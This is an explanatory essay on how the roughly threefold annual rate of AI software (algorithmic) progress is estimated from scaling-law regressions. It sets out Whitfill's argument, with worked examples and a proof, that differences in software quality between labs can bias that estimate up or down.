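# Differences in software quality between AI labs and the estimated rate of software progress

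## What does it mean for AI software to improve threefold a year?

AI developers make their models more capable by using more computation for training and by getting more out of each unit of computation, for example through better model design or better-chosen training text. Researchers call the second kind of improvement software progress, or more often algorithmic progress. They usually measure it by how quickly it reduces the computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability. The figure most people quote is about threefold a year. At that rate, a developer could match last year's model with a third of the computation used to train it.

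Researchers infer this number from records of models that companies and universities chose to build. They usually assume that every developer, or "lab", is equally good at building models on any given date. But labs differ in how well they build models, which could distort the estimate.

### Compute, loss and benchmark scores

A language model has a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A lab trains the model by adjusting them so that it better predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is approximately 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Chinchilla, which DeepMind described in 2022, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

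Loss is one of two common measures of how good the resulting model is. It is the model's average prediction error on text, so lower is better. More precisely, it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 14%. Loss changes smoothly as models grow, which makes it convenient for statistics, but people don't buy a model because of its loss.

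Benchmark scores are closer to what users care about. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and the score is usually the share a model gets right. Each benchmark can only compare models within a range of ability, because weaker models all score near zero and stronger ones all get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tries to solve this by fitting 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, to a single scale. It gives each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number. The predicted score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal. A single number per model is a simplification, because models have different strengths. Claude models, for example, scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one that involves images.

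### The same capability for less compute

"Software" has a broad meaning in this literature. *AI software progress*, a page maintained by the research group Epoch AI, includes data quality and training techniques as well as algorithms. Software quality is the factor by which these together multiply the value of a lab's training compute. If one lab needs 9 × 10²⁴ operations to reach a certain score and a second lab needs 3 × 10²⁴, the second lab's software quality is three times the first's. If the second lab then uses the full 9 × 10²⁴ operations, its effective compute (training compute multiplied by software quality) is 2.7 × 10²⁵, with the first lab's software quality set to 1. Only ratios of software quality are meaningful, because it has no natural unit.

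The same comparison can be made between models from different dates. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey from February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with the much older GPT-3. The two models took about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Ho uses the rise in MMLU scores with compute among OpenAI's models to work out how much extra compute the older software would have needed to close the gap. The result implies that software improved two- to fivefold a year.

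The result of that calculation depends on the benchmark and the level of performance one picks, as Ho pointed out in an earlier blog post, *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*. In image recognition, changing the level alone could shift the estimated halving time by a factor of ten. The result can also depend on the direction of the comparison. The extra compute that 2020 methods would need to match 2024 results may differ from the compute that 2024 methods would save in matching 2020 results. The two agree only if better software saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, and anyone who quotes a single annual figure is assuming that it does.

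### The scaling law

Loss falls with scale regularly enough to write down. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the final losses with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as parameters and text increase. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later reconstructed 240 of these data points from a published chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. The corrected values are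 E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

The scaling exponent β will matter most in what follows. With β at 0.366, one percent more training tokens shrinks the data penalty by about 0.37%, and doubling the tokens shrinks it by 22%. If the other two terms are negligible, β is the percentage by which loss falls when data rises by one percent with software held fixed. Better software multiplies D in the formula, so if a lab gets twice as much out of each token, its D tokens count as 2D.

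Chinchilla is an example of a software gain in these terms. It used roughly the same training compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments implied that this was a poor balance between model size and training text. Chinchilla, a quarter of the size and trained on more than four times as much text, outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks.

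The published figures allow a rough estimate of the gain. With the corrected values, the formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.817 + 0.050 + 0.132, or about 2.00, and Chinchilla 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075, or about 1.97. To reach Chinchilla's loss while keeping Gopher's balance of text to parameters, DeepMind would have had to multiply both by about 1.52. That would have multiplied compute by 2.3, from 5.0 × 10²³ to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is twice what Chinchilla used. So the better balance roughly doubled software quality. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the same change reduced the compute needed by a factor of two to four, depending on scale.

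### Growth rates and annual factors

"Threefold a year" is an annual factor. Statistical work mostly uses a continuous growth rate, written g, and the two are related by

annual factor = e^g, and doubling time = ln 2 / g.

A growth rate of g = 0.69 per year means doubling every year, and g = 1.10 means tripling. A hat marks an estimate, so ĝ is the growth rate a researcher reports and g is the true rate.

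Most talk of "threefold" rests on an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024), who fitted a version of the scaling law to some 231 language models. Their published coefficients imply a growth rate of ĝ = 0.96 per year (0.06 from better use of parameters plus 0.90 from better use of data). This is a yearly factor of e^0.96 = 2.6, or a doubling time of 0.693/0.96 = 0.72 years (8.7 months). They report a median doubling time of 8.4 months and round it to eight, which gives a yearly factor of 2.8, so "threefold" is a slightly generous rounding. Their 95% interval for the doubling time, 4.5 to 14.3 months, converts to yearly factors of 6.3 and 1.8. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) probably takes its "roughly 2-6x per year" from this interval, since it credits the figure to a 2024 study.

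Growth rates are convenient because we can add them instead of multiplying yearly factors. We write s for the growth rate of the physical input, whether compute or data. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so s = 1.61. If software also improves threefold a year, effective compute grows at 1.10 + 1.61 = 2.71 per year, a factor of 15. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly multiplies 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for software to get about 11, which it rounds down to 10.

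It is easy to confuse the growth rate with the annual factor when someone calls progress "nine times slower". The nine-fold figure in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025), a first-pass estimate, applies to the growth rate. Dividing a growth rate of 0.96 per year by nine gives 0.107, which is an annual factor of 1.11 and a doubling time of six and a half years. Dividing the annual factor itself by nine would give 0.29, which would mean software was getting rapidly worse.

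### Regression slopes and omitted variables

Compute and software have improved together, so estimating g from historical records requires deciding how much of each improvement in performance came from compute and how much from software. The usual tool is regression, which finds the straight line that best fits the data. The line's slope is the change in the outcome associated with one more unit of the input. When both variables are in logarithms, the slope is roughly the percentage change in the outcome associated with a 1% change in the input, so a regression of log loss on log data can estimate β.

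An estimated slope can mislead when an unmeasured factor varies with the input. Suppose that each extra weekly hour of training takes one minute off an amateur runner's ten-kilometre time. Ordinary runners train four hours a week and finish in 50 minutes. Gifted runners have a natural advantage of six minutes and train eight hours because they enjoy winning, so they finish in 50 − 4 − 6 = 40 minutes. A researcher who knows the runners' hours and times but not their talent sees a ten-minute improvement for four more hours and concludes that each extra hour takes off two and a half minutes.

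Suppose instead that the gifted runners train for only four hours and the ordinary ones for eight. The gifted finish in 44 minutes and the ordinary in 46, so training appears to make people slower. Talent, the omitted variable, distorts the slope only because it is related to how much people train. The direction of the error depends on whether talented runners train more or less than everyone else. Collecting data on more runners of the same kind wouldn't remove the error.

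### How far apart the published estimates are

Ho's 2026 survey collects the main estimates for language models. Including error bars, they range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The corresponding growth rates are 0.1 and 5.7, a roughly sixtyfold difference. The table gives the central figures, with Ho's own guess in the last row. The 2025 estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker is a statistical fit, like the 2024 estimate. Aaron Scher's estimate, from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. The growth rates are converted from the published factors.

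| Estimate | Annual factor | Range | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 (95%) | 1.1 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 | 2 to 40 (95%) | 1.1 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 2 to 50 (95%, across model families) | 1.8 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 | 2 to 200 (80%) | 3.0 |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) | 2.3 |

The 2024 estimate has a much wider range in Ho's table than in the original paper because the table uses a recalculation on updated data. Ho's best guess also covers more than the older estimates, since it is meant to include post-training, the further tuning that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. The 2024 paper left this out, so part of the gap between 3 and 10 may come from measuring different things. Ho has little confidence in this best guess and says it might change from one day to the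 next.

Estimates of the rate agree closely in some sources and vary widely in others. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, lists three similar figures: Epoch AI's eight-month halving, a rate of about three times a year that Gundlach and colleagues derived from falling prices, and "maybe ~4x/year" from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei's figure is avowedly a guess, so the agreement is weaker than it looks. *The Closing Window* (2026), a policy paper, cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) still found that sources differed by an order of magnitude.

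Some of this spread comes from limited data. Labs often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks stop being useful before anyone can track progress on them for long. Labs may also tune models to do well on the benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is. Ho also questions the 2024 paper, on which Ho was a lead author. It assumed that software quality depended only on the date and was the same for every lab, which Ho now calls "clearly false". More data of the same kind would narrow the error bars but wouldn't correct this assumption.

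## How is the rate estimated, and where are all labs assumed to be equally good?

The threefold figure is based on an estimate by Ho and colleagues, who released their paper in March 2024 and published a revised version at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year. They fitted a scaling law in which software improves steadily over time, then used it to calculate how much less compute a newer model needs to reach the same loss. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu had already applied this approach to image recognition in 2022. Using about a hundred models, they estimated that effective compute doubled every nine months (95% interval 4 to 25 months), according to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*.

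### The data

Ho and colleagues collected some 400 models from about 200 papers and did their own tests on 25 of them. They could use only models with a known publication date, number of parameters, training data size and loss on a standard test text, which left about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Papers usually report the loss as perplexity, which is e^L for a loss of L. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to choosing at random among 20 equally likely tokens, and to a loss of ln 20, or 3.0.

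The test texts were WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which come from Wikipedia and share one test set, and Penn Treebank, an older collection of newspaper text. Researchers had used them for so long that old and new models often have scores on the same text. But relying on them meant that most models in the sample were small. Among those with a compute estimate, about 80% used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² operations, and the top of that range is a sixtieth of what Chinchilla used. More than half weren't transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. Most of the non-transformers were recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time.

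The researchers left out models that look up documents while they run, compressed models, and models trained to imitate another model, because they expected these to scale differently. They also kept at most three models per paper, so that a project with many models, such as Meta's OPT with 14, wouldn't count too heavily.

### Adding the date to the scaling law

The starting point was the Chinchilla scaling law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. Ho and colleagues multiplied the parameters and the data by factors that grow with time:

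N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y is the model's release date in fractional years, and Y₀ is a fixed reference year. The rates α′ and β′ describe how fast labs get better at using parameters and data, respectively. If β′ were 0.69, one training token in 2020 would have the same effect as two in 2019.

These two definitions contain the common-quality assumption. Besides N and D, they vary only with the date and have no term for who built the model. A university group's model published on the same day as DeepMind's Gopher is assigned the same software quality, so any difference between the two losses has to come from parameters, data or random error. Whitfill points out that, taken literally, this assumption would rule out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI in 2025, or xAI having better ones than academia.

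A less strict reading is that the formula describes an average trend, with individual labs scattered around it. The scatter would do little harm if it were unrelated to how much data each lab used, but Whitfill objects that the two are probably related.

Putting the effective quantities into the scaling law gives the equation that Ho and colleagues fitted:

L = (A/N^α_param) × e^(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β_data) × e^(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

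E has gone because their data were too noisy to estimate it. The exponents α_param and β_data describe what more parameters and more data do to the loss. The other two coefficients, α_year and β_year, are the speeds at which the two loss terms shrink each year if N and D stay the same. They aren't yet rates of software progress. The scaling exponent also acts on the quality factor, so β_year equals β_data times β′, and recovering the rate requires a division:

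β′ = β_year / β_data, and likewise α′ = α_year / α_param

### Ninety versions of the equation

Such an equation can take many forms. Software might improve the use of parameters, data or both. The coefficients might differ between benchmarks, and transformers might have their own exponents. Ho and colleagues fitted 15 structures, each with six strengths of regularisation (a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero), making 90 versions. They compared these by leave-one-out cross-validation, which means fitting the equation to every model except one, predicting the missing model's loss, and repeating this for each model.

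The researchers chose model 7, in which A and B differ between benchmarks and everything else is common to all three. Its average squared error was 0.0486. Model 10 did slightly better, at 0.0485, but it has a separate rate of progress for each benchmark, and they wanted one rate and fewer coefficients. Versions without any software progress had errors of 0.063 or more, so allowing for some improvement over time fits the data better.

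Cross-validation is less informative about the speed of that improvement. It scores equations by how well they predict loss, and two equations can predict loss equally well while attributing different shares of the reduction in loss to the date and the training data. The ten best versions had nearly the same prediction error, but the doubling times pooled from them have a 95% interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

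### From the coefficients to 0.96 per year

The coefficients of model 7 in the March 2024 version were as follows.

| Coefficient | What it measures | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| β_data | Effect of more training data | 0.040 | 0.023 to 0.062 |
| β_year | Yearly fall in the data term | 0.036 | −0.002 to 0.080 |
| α_param | Effect of more parameters | 0.068 | 0.045 to 0.127 |
| α_year | Yearly fall in the parameter term | 0.004 | −0.058 to 0.032 |

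With data held fixed, a year of better software shrinks the data term by about 3.5%. Getting the same reduction from data alone would take 2.46 times as many tokens (e^(0.036/0.040) = e^0.90). This multiple is large because the fitted exponent is low; controlled experiments give one about nine times higher. For the parameter term, a year of progress is equivalent to 6% more parameters (e^(0.004/0.068) = e^0.06).

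Since compute is proportional to parameters times data, the two growth rates add:

ĝ = 0.036/0.040 + 0.004/0.068 = 0.90 + 0.06 = 0.96 per year

That is a factor of 2.6 a year, or a doubling time of 8.7 months. The reported 8.4 months differs slightly because it is the median of 100 refits to randomly resampled data.

The sample gives better evidence that software improved than of whether labs improved their use of data or of parameters. Nearly all of the measured progress appears to come from better use of data, but both yearly coefficients in the table have intervals that include zero. In the refits, a high α_year tended to come with a low β_year and vice versa, but their sum was positive in about 95% of the refits.

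### Software progress as a residual

The division by the exponent matters more than it may seem to. To see why, suppose that models have so many parameters that only the data term counts, a simplification that Whitfill also makes. Taking logarithms turns the fitted equation into a straight-line relation:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀)

Let s be the yearly growth of log data in the sample, and h the yearly fall in log loss. A least-squares fit always reproduces the average trend over time, so whatever values it produces for the two coefficients, they satisfy h = β̂s + β̂_year. The first part is the improvement that the regression assigns to more data. The second part is everything else. Dividing by β̂ and rearranging gives

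ĝ = β̂_year/β̂ = h/β̂ − s

The estimated rate of software progress is the growth in data that would have produced the total yearly improvement, minus the growth in data that actually took place. No one measures software quality directly.

An error in the exponent therefore causes a proportionally larger error in the rate. Suppose, for example, that training data doubled every year, so that s = 0.69. With the coefficients above, h = 0.036 + 0.040 × 0.69 = 0.0637. Dividing by the exponent converts this into data, giving 0.0637/0.040 = 1.59, and subtracting 0.69 leaves the same 0.90 as before. If the exponent is 10% too low, the 1.59 becomes 11% too high. The 0.69 doesn't change, so the whole excess ends up in the remainder, which becomes about 20% too high.

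The 95% interval for β_data, 0.023 to 0.062, is much wider than 10%. At the lower end, the same total improvement would imply a rate of 0.0637/0.023 − 0.69 = 2.08 per year, or eightfold growth a year. At the upper end, the rate would be 0.33, or 1.4-fold growth a year.

Ho and colleagues found an extreme case of this when they tried an equation with training compute as the only physical input. Its fitted exponent was 0.004, and its doubling times were between one and five months, which would mean that software improves roughly fivefold to four-thousandfold a year. They were right to reject the equation. It predicted loss far less accurately than the others, and it implies that a model with a single parameter would do as well as one with a trillion, given enough text.

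The estimate ĝ resembles the Solow residual in economics. In the 1950s Robert Solow measured technical progress as the part of economic growth that growth in capital and labour did not account for. The Solow residual includes everything the researcher failed to measure, and so does ĝ. For example, newer models can process longer stretches of text, which helps them predict the next token. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that this lowers loss each year by 10 to 60% as much as algorithmic progress does.

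Solow weighted capital and labour by their shares of national income, which he could look up separately. Ho and colleagues had to estimate their weight, the scaling exponent, in the same regression and from the same models as the remainder. This is a weakness that Solow's calculation didn't have, because if something distorts the exponent, the calculation includes no outside figure to correct it.

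### What the researchers conceded and checked

Ho and colleagues acknowledged that their main difficulty was separating the contribution of better algorithms from that of scale. Labs scaled up their models in the same years that they improved their algorithms, so the sample contains few cases of one without the other. They also couldn't distinguish better algorithms from better training text, since both reduce the data a model needs. And they were wary of extending the trend over many years. From 2014 to 2023 it implies a 22,000-fold saving in compute, but their data contain no direct example of a saving even half that size.

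They then varied the method to see whether the estimate changed. The table gives the main results from the March 2024 version.

| Change to the method | Doubling time in months (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| None (model 7) | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) |
| Assume the best balance of parameters and data | 8.6 (4.5 to 14.5) |
| Include the irreducible loss E | 8.8 (4.2 to 18.7) |
| Allow for the size of the token vocabulary | 8.0 (4.0 to 17.1) |
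| Keep all models from each paper and let their errors correlate | 8.1 (2.9 to 13.8) |
| Count repeated passes over the data, leaving out models for which the number is unknown | 3.5 (1.4 to 20.9) |
| Count repeated passes, assuming one where the number is unknown | 9.1 (4.8 to 16.9) |

Most of the medians are close together, which suggests that the estimate is not very sensitive to how loss and data are measured or to which mathematical form is used. But every row assumes that software quality depends on the date and not on the lab. If labs with better software also had larger datasets, the exponent would absorb part of their advantage in each fit, and the fits could all give similar but wrong rates. Testing this assumption would require a change such as adding a developer fixed effect (a separate constant for each lab).

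The check on correlated errors comes closest to addressing differences between labs. If one model in a paper had a lower loss than the equation predicted, other models in that paper tended to as well, with a correlation of about 0.45, which Ho and colleagues consider not very strong. We would expect such a correlation if some groups were better at building models than others, but the testing procedure shared by a paper's models could also produce it. Ho and colleagues allowed for the correlation when weighting the models and calculating the uncertainty. But they assumed that whatever a paper's models have in common is unrelated to the size of their training data, which is the point in dispute.

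In another part of the paper, the researchers did let models from the same date differ in quality, but by architecture rather than by developer. They added a term for transformers and found that a transformer needed about 7 times less compute than other architectures to reach the same loss (95% interval 3.3 to 46), which is a sizeable gap in software quality.

The extra term also changed the other coefficients. Dividing them as before gives 0.055/0.029 − 0.035/0.079 = 1.90 − 0.44 = 1.45 per year, or 4.3-fold, compared with 2.6-fold without the term. The rate rose even though the equation now counts the switch to transformers separately. β_year went up from 0.036 to 0.055 and the data exponent dropped from 0.040 to 0.029, which more than doubled the data part of the rate and outweighed a fall in the parameter part. The intervals are wide enough for chance to explain the change, so this is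 poor evidence that the true rate is higher. But it suggests that the estimate can change considerably when the equation allows for even one difference between models of the same age.

### Later corrections

Before the NeurIPS publication, Ho and colleagues rechecked their data and fixed the errors they found. The doubling time of model 7 fell from 8.4 to 6.1 months (90% interval 3.3 to 11.3), which raises the yearly factor from 2.7 to 3.9. The exponent β_data fell from 0.040 to 0.030, while β_year barely moved, from 0.036 to 0.038. The change in β_data was well inside the exponent's original interval, but it alone would have raised the data part of the rate by about a third, from 0.90 to 1.20 per year. The change in β_year alone would have raised it only to 0.95.

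The corrected data also changed the result of the check on correlated errors, which now gives a doubling time of 4.5 months, compared with 6.1 months for the main method. The two estimates were almost equal before the correction. Their intervals still overlap heavily.

The paper's headline estimate stayed at about eight months because the researchers now based it on estimates pooled across different equation structures. The pooled median is 7.5 months, equivalent to a factor of 3.0 a year. The published abstract gives a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months.

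That interval is probably the source of the range of 1.5 to 64 times a year that Ho gives for the paper in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, since doubling times of 22 and 2 months convert to those factors. Ho's table labels it a 95% interval, but the 95% interval in the published paper is wider, at 0.9 to 24.6 months, or 1.4 to about 10,000 times a year. The researchers reasonably doubt the very fast end. But their method can't rule out such values statistically, so its estimate of the rate is very imprecise, even before considering differences between labs.

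Whitfill also found a bug in the paper's code. According to a note in Ho's survey, it didn't change the numbers very much.

None of these corrections changed the assumption that software quality depends only on the date. Ho now considers that assumption "clearly false" and calls Whitfill's objection potentially devastating for the paper. Ho still finds progress of several times a year plausible, partly because different estimation methods all allow for rates that fast. This support is weaker because, as Ho acknowledges, the methods mostly share the same weaknesses, and all the pre-training estimates in the survey come from models that labs chose to build.

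## Why do differences between labs distort the estimated rate?

Differences in software quality distort the estimate only if labs with better software train on either more or less data than their contemporaries. The fitted scaling exponent then includes part of the effect of software, which makes the estimated rate of progress wrong too. Whitfill worked out the direction of this error in August 2025.

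### A term for the lab

Whitfill keeps Ho and colleagues' exponential trend but lets each model lie above or below it. If q is the factor by which a lab's software multiplies its training data, then

ln q = g(Y − Y₀) + ε

The growth rate g is what Ho and colleagues call β′. The new term ε is a model's distance from the trend, in logs. At ε = 0.25, a lab gets e^0.25 = 1.28 times as much out of each token as a lab on the trend at that date, and at ε = −0.25 it gets 0.78 times as much.

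Whitfill defines ε as what remains after fitting the best straight line to ln q over time, so it must average zero and be uncorrelated with the date. However, this definition also means that g describes the average model in the sample. If companies with good software gradually replaced university groups in the data, g would include that change, even if no individual lab had improved that quickly.

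If only the data term of the scaling law counts, as before, log loss is now

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − βε

with β_year = βg. A researcher who makes the common-quality assumption fits this equation without the last term. The simplification is drastic, since the data term makes up only about 4% of Chinchilla's loss under the corrected scaling law. But it turns the problem into a familiar one, an omitted variable, which plays the same part as talent did for the amateur runners.

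If ε were unrelated to D, it would be noise that widens the confidence intervals, but with enough models the estimates would still approach the true values. So even large gaps between labs, such as the up to 61-fold differences in compute needs measured in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), don't by themselves show that the estimated rate is wrong. Whitfill expects ε and D to be related because labs choose how much to spend on training after seeing how good their software is, for example in smaller experiments.

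### An example with four models

We use made-up numbers to show how the error arises. Two labs each release a model in year 0 and another in year 1. The true exponent β is 0.3, and software improves at g = 0.5 per year, an annual factor of 1.65. Both labs multiply their data by e each year, so s = 1, and the large-data lab always uses e² ≈ 7.4 times as much data as the small-data lab. We measure D relative to a reference dataset and set ln B to zero. One lab has ε = +0.25 and the other has ε = −0.25, a gap equal to one year of software progress.

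The table gives the log losses under three arrangements. In the last one, the small-data lab has the better software in year 0 and the large-data lab does in year 1.

| Model | ln D | ln L if the small-data lab is better | ln L if the large-data lab is better | ln L if the lead changes hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-data lab, year 0 | −1 | 0.225 | 0.375 | 0.225 |
| Large-data lab, year 0 | 1 | −0.225 | −0.375 | −0.225 |
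| Small-data lab, year 1 | 0 | −0.225 | −0.075 | −0.075 |
| Large-data lab, year 1 | 2 | −0.675 | −0.825 | −0.825 |

When the small-data lab has better software, the large-data lab's log loss is only 0.45 lower in each year. The large-data lab has two more log units of data, so a researcher estimates an exponent of 0.45/2 = 0.225. The extra data alone would have lowered log loss by 0.6, but the lab's worse software raised it by 0.15. From year 0 to year 1, average log loss falls by 0.45. The researcher attributes 0.225 of this to one more log unit of data and the remaining 0.225 to software, then divides the software portion by the exponent and gets 0.225/0.225 = 1.0 per year, which is twice the true growth rate.

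If the large-data lab has better software, its data and software both lower its losses, and the fitted exponent is 0.75/2 = 0.375. The fit then attributes 0.375 of the yearly fall to data and 0.075 to software, so the estimated rate is 0.075/0.375 = 0.2.

| Lab with better software | Fitted exponent | Yearly fall credited to software | Estimated rate per year | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
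| Small-data lab | 0.225 | 0.225 | 1.0 | 2.72 |
| Large-data lab | 0.375 | 0.075 | 0.2 | 1.22 |
| Lead changes hands | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.5 | 1.65 |

The estimated doubling times are eight months, three and a half years, and seventeen months, and only the last is correct. In all three cases, software improved at the same speed and the gap in software quality between labs was the same.

The equation also fits better in the two cases where it gives the wrong rate. It reproduces all four losses exactly when one lab stays ahead, but misses each by 0.075 when the lead changes hands, even though it then gives the right rate. A researcher can't detect this error by checking how well the equation predicts. The cross-validation that Ho and colleagues used to choose between equations wouldn't detect it either, because in the two misleading cases an equation fitted to any three of the models would predict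 the fourth's loss exactly.

### The theorem and its proof

Whitfill's theorem generalises the example. In a large sample, the error in the estimated rate has the opposite sign to Cov(ln D, ε), the covariance between log data and the lab-specific part of software quality. The estimated rate is therefore too low if labs with better software use more data, and too high if they use less.

The theorem has four conditions. The first three are easy to accept: training data must have grown over time, more data must lower loss, and software must have improved. The fourth is that the covariance Cov(ln D, ε) isn't too negative. It must be greater than −V, where V is the variance of log data that remains after removing its trend over time.

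The proof starts from the fact that least squares makes the fitted errors uncorrelated with each variable in the equation. Applying this to data and to the date gives two equations. The hats denote the values the estimates approach as the sample grows.

Cov(ln D, ln L) = −β̂ Var(ln D) − β̂_year Cov(ln D, Y)

Cov(Y, ln L) = −β̂ Cov(ln D, Y) − β̂_year Var(Y)

The next step is to work out the same two covariances from the true model:

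Cov(ln D, ln L) = −β Var(ln D) − β_year Cov(ln D, Y) − β Cov(ln D, ε)

Cov(Y, ln L) = −β Cov(ln D, Y) − β_year Var(Y)

The term ε appears only in the covariance with data, because it is unrelated to the date. Both pairs of equations describe the same covariances, so we can set them equal and solve for the two estimates. The result is easier to read with two abbreviations. The growth rate of data is s = Cov(ln D, Y)/Var(Y), which is the slope of log data against time. The selection coefficient is δ = Cov(ln D, ε)/V. It measures how much log software quality changes, among models of the same date, with each extra log unit of data. Then

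β̂ = β(1 + δ)

β̂_year = β_year − βδs

An extra log unit of data comes with δ extra log units of software, so the fitted exponent measures the effect of both. The coefficient on the date is also wrong, even though ε is unrelated to the date. Data grows by s each year, and the regression overstates the effect of each unit of that growth by βδ, so it understates the effect of the date. *Estimating Production Functions Using Inputs to Control for Unobservables* (Levinsohn and Petrin, 2000) describes the same spillover in factories. If only labour responds to a factory's productivity, but factories with more labour also have more capital, the estimated effect of capital can be too low.

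Dividing the second estimate by the first gives the estimated rate, and rearranging gives the true one:

ĝ = (g − δs)/(1 + δ), or g = ĝ + δ(ĝ + s)

The error is therefore ĝ − g = −δ(g + s)/(1 + δ). The first three conditions make g + s positive and the fourth makes 1 + δ positive, so the error has the opposite sign to δ, which completes the proof. In the four-model example, δ is −0.25 when the small-data lab is better, and the formula for ĝ gives (0.5 + 0.25)/0.75 = 1.0, as before.

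At δ = −1, labs with better software would use so much less data that effective data would be unrelated to dataset size among models of the same date. The fitted exponent would be zero, so the researcher couldn't divide by it. Below −1, more data would appear to raise loss, which anyone would notice. The risk is greatest just above −1, where the exponent is small but still looks believable.

The error is also larger when the selection coefficient δ is negative than when it is positive by the same amount. With g = 0.5 and s = 1, a δ of −0.5 raises the estimate to 2.0 per year, or 7.4-fold, and −0.75 raises it to 5.0, or about 150-fold. A δ of +0.5 lowers it to zero, which would mean no software progress. The estimate never falls below −s, however large δ becomes, but it grows without limit as δ approaches −1.

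Whitfill's simulations, which use the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' sample, agree with the theorem. But the theorem covers a single input, and Ho and colleagues' equation includes both parameters and data. Whitfill notes that the same argument applies to parameters alone. But Levinsohn and Petrin warn that when several inputs are all related to productivity, it is generally impossible to say in which direction each coefficient is wrong. For the full equation, the theorem is therefore a good guide to how the error arises but a less reliable guide to its direction.

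### Credit moves between scale and software

The total yearly fall in log loss comes out right whatever δ is. The fit reproduces the average trend, and ε is unrelated to the date, so the fitted total equals the true one:

β̂s + β̂_year = βs + β_year = β(g + s)

In the four-model example, the total was 0.45 (0.3 × 1.5) in every case. Selection changes only how much of the total is attributed to scale and how much to software. A forecaster who expects data and software to keep growing at their old rates will therefore predict loss correctly even with a badly wrong ĝ. The forecast will be wrong when the two stop growing together, for instance when a lab stops scaling and relies on better software alone.

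The formula holds for any single input, including compute. Suppose a regression on compute gave the familiar threefold rate (ĝ = 1.10) while compute grew fivefold a year (s = 1.61). The sum of ĝ and s is 2.71, so each change of 0.1 in δ changes the implied true rate by 0.27. The true rate would be 0.83 per year, or 2.3-fold, at δ = −0.1 and 1.37, or 3.9-fold, at δ = +0.1. At δ = −0.41 there would be no software progress. These aren't corrected estimates, because the two growth rates come from different samples, but they show that a modest relationship between software and compute is enough to change the implied rate a lot.

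The same reasoning applies to other measures of capability. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also calculate software progress as a residual, but from the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. An error in the estimated effect of compute would distort their rate in the same way, although they estimated that effect from two model families rather than by comparing labs.

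The formula also assumes that software multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme alternative in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute and A is the state of algorithms. Better algorithms help only labs with enough compute to use them. Among labs with T below A, capability is T², so a lab with twice the compute gets twice the benefit from software, even though every lab knows the same algorithms. In Whitfill's terms, δ is 1, and a regression of capability on compute and date would show no software progress.

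Zero is the correct answer for someone who wants to know how much labs would improve if they stopped adding compute, even though the average software multiplier in this example does grow. A positive δ therefore doesn't prove that some labs have secrets the others lack.

### Would a lab with better software use more data?

Whitfill gives an argument in each direction and considers the sign of δ hard to know. Labs with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms, because a team that can collect and clean huge amounts of text tends to be good at the rest of the work. A large budget probably strengthens this link, since it lets a lab hire strong researchers as well as buy compute. If the labs with the most data do have the best algorithms, δ is positive and software has improved faster than the estimates suggest.

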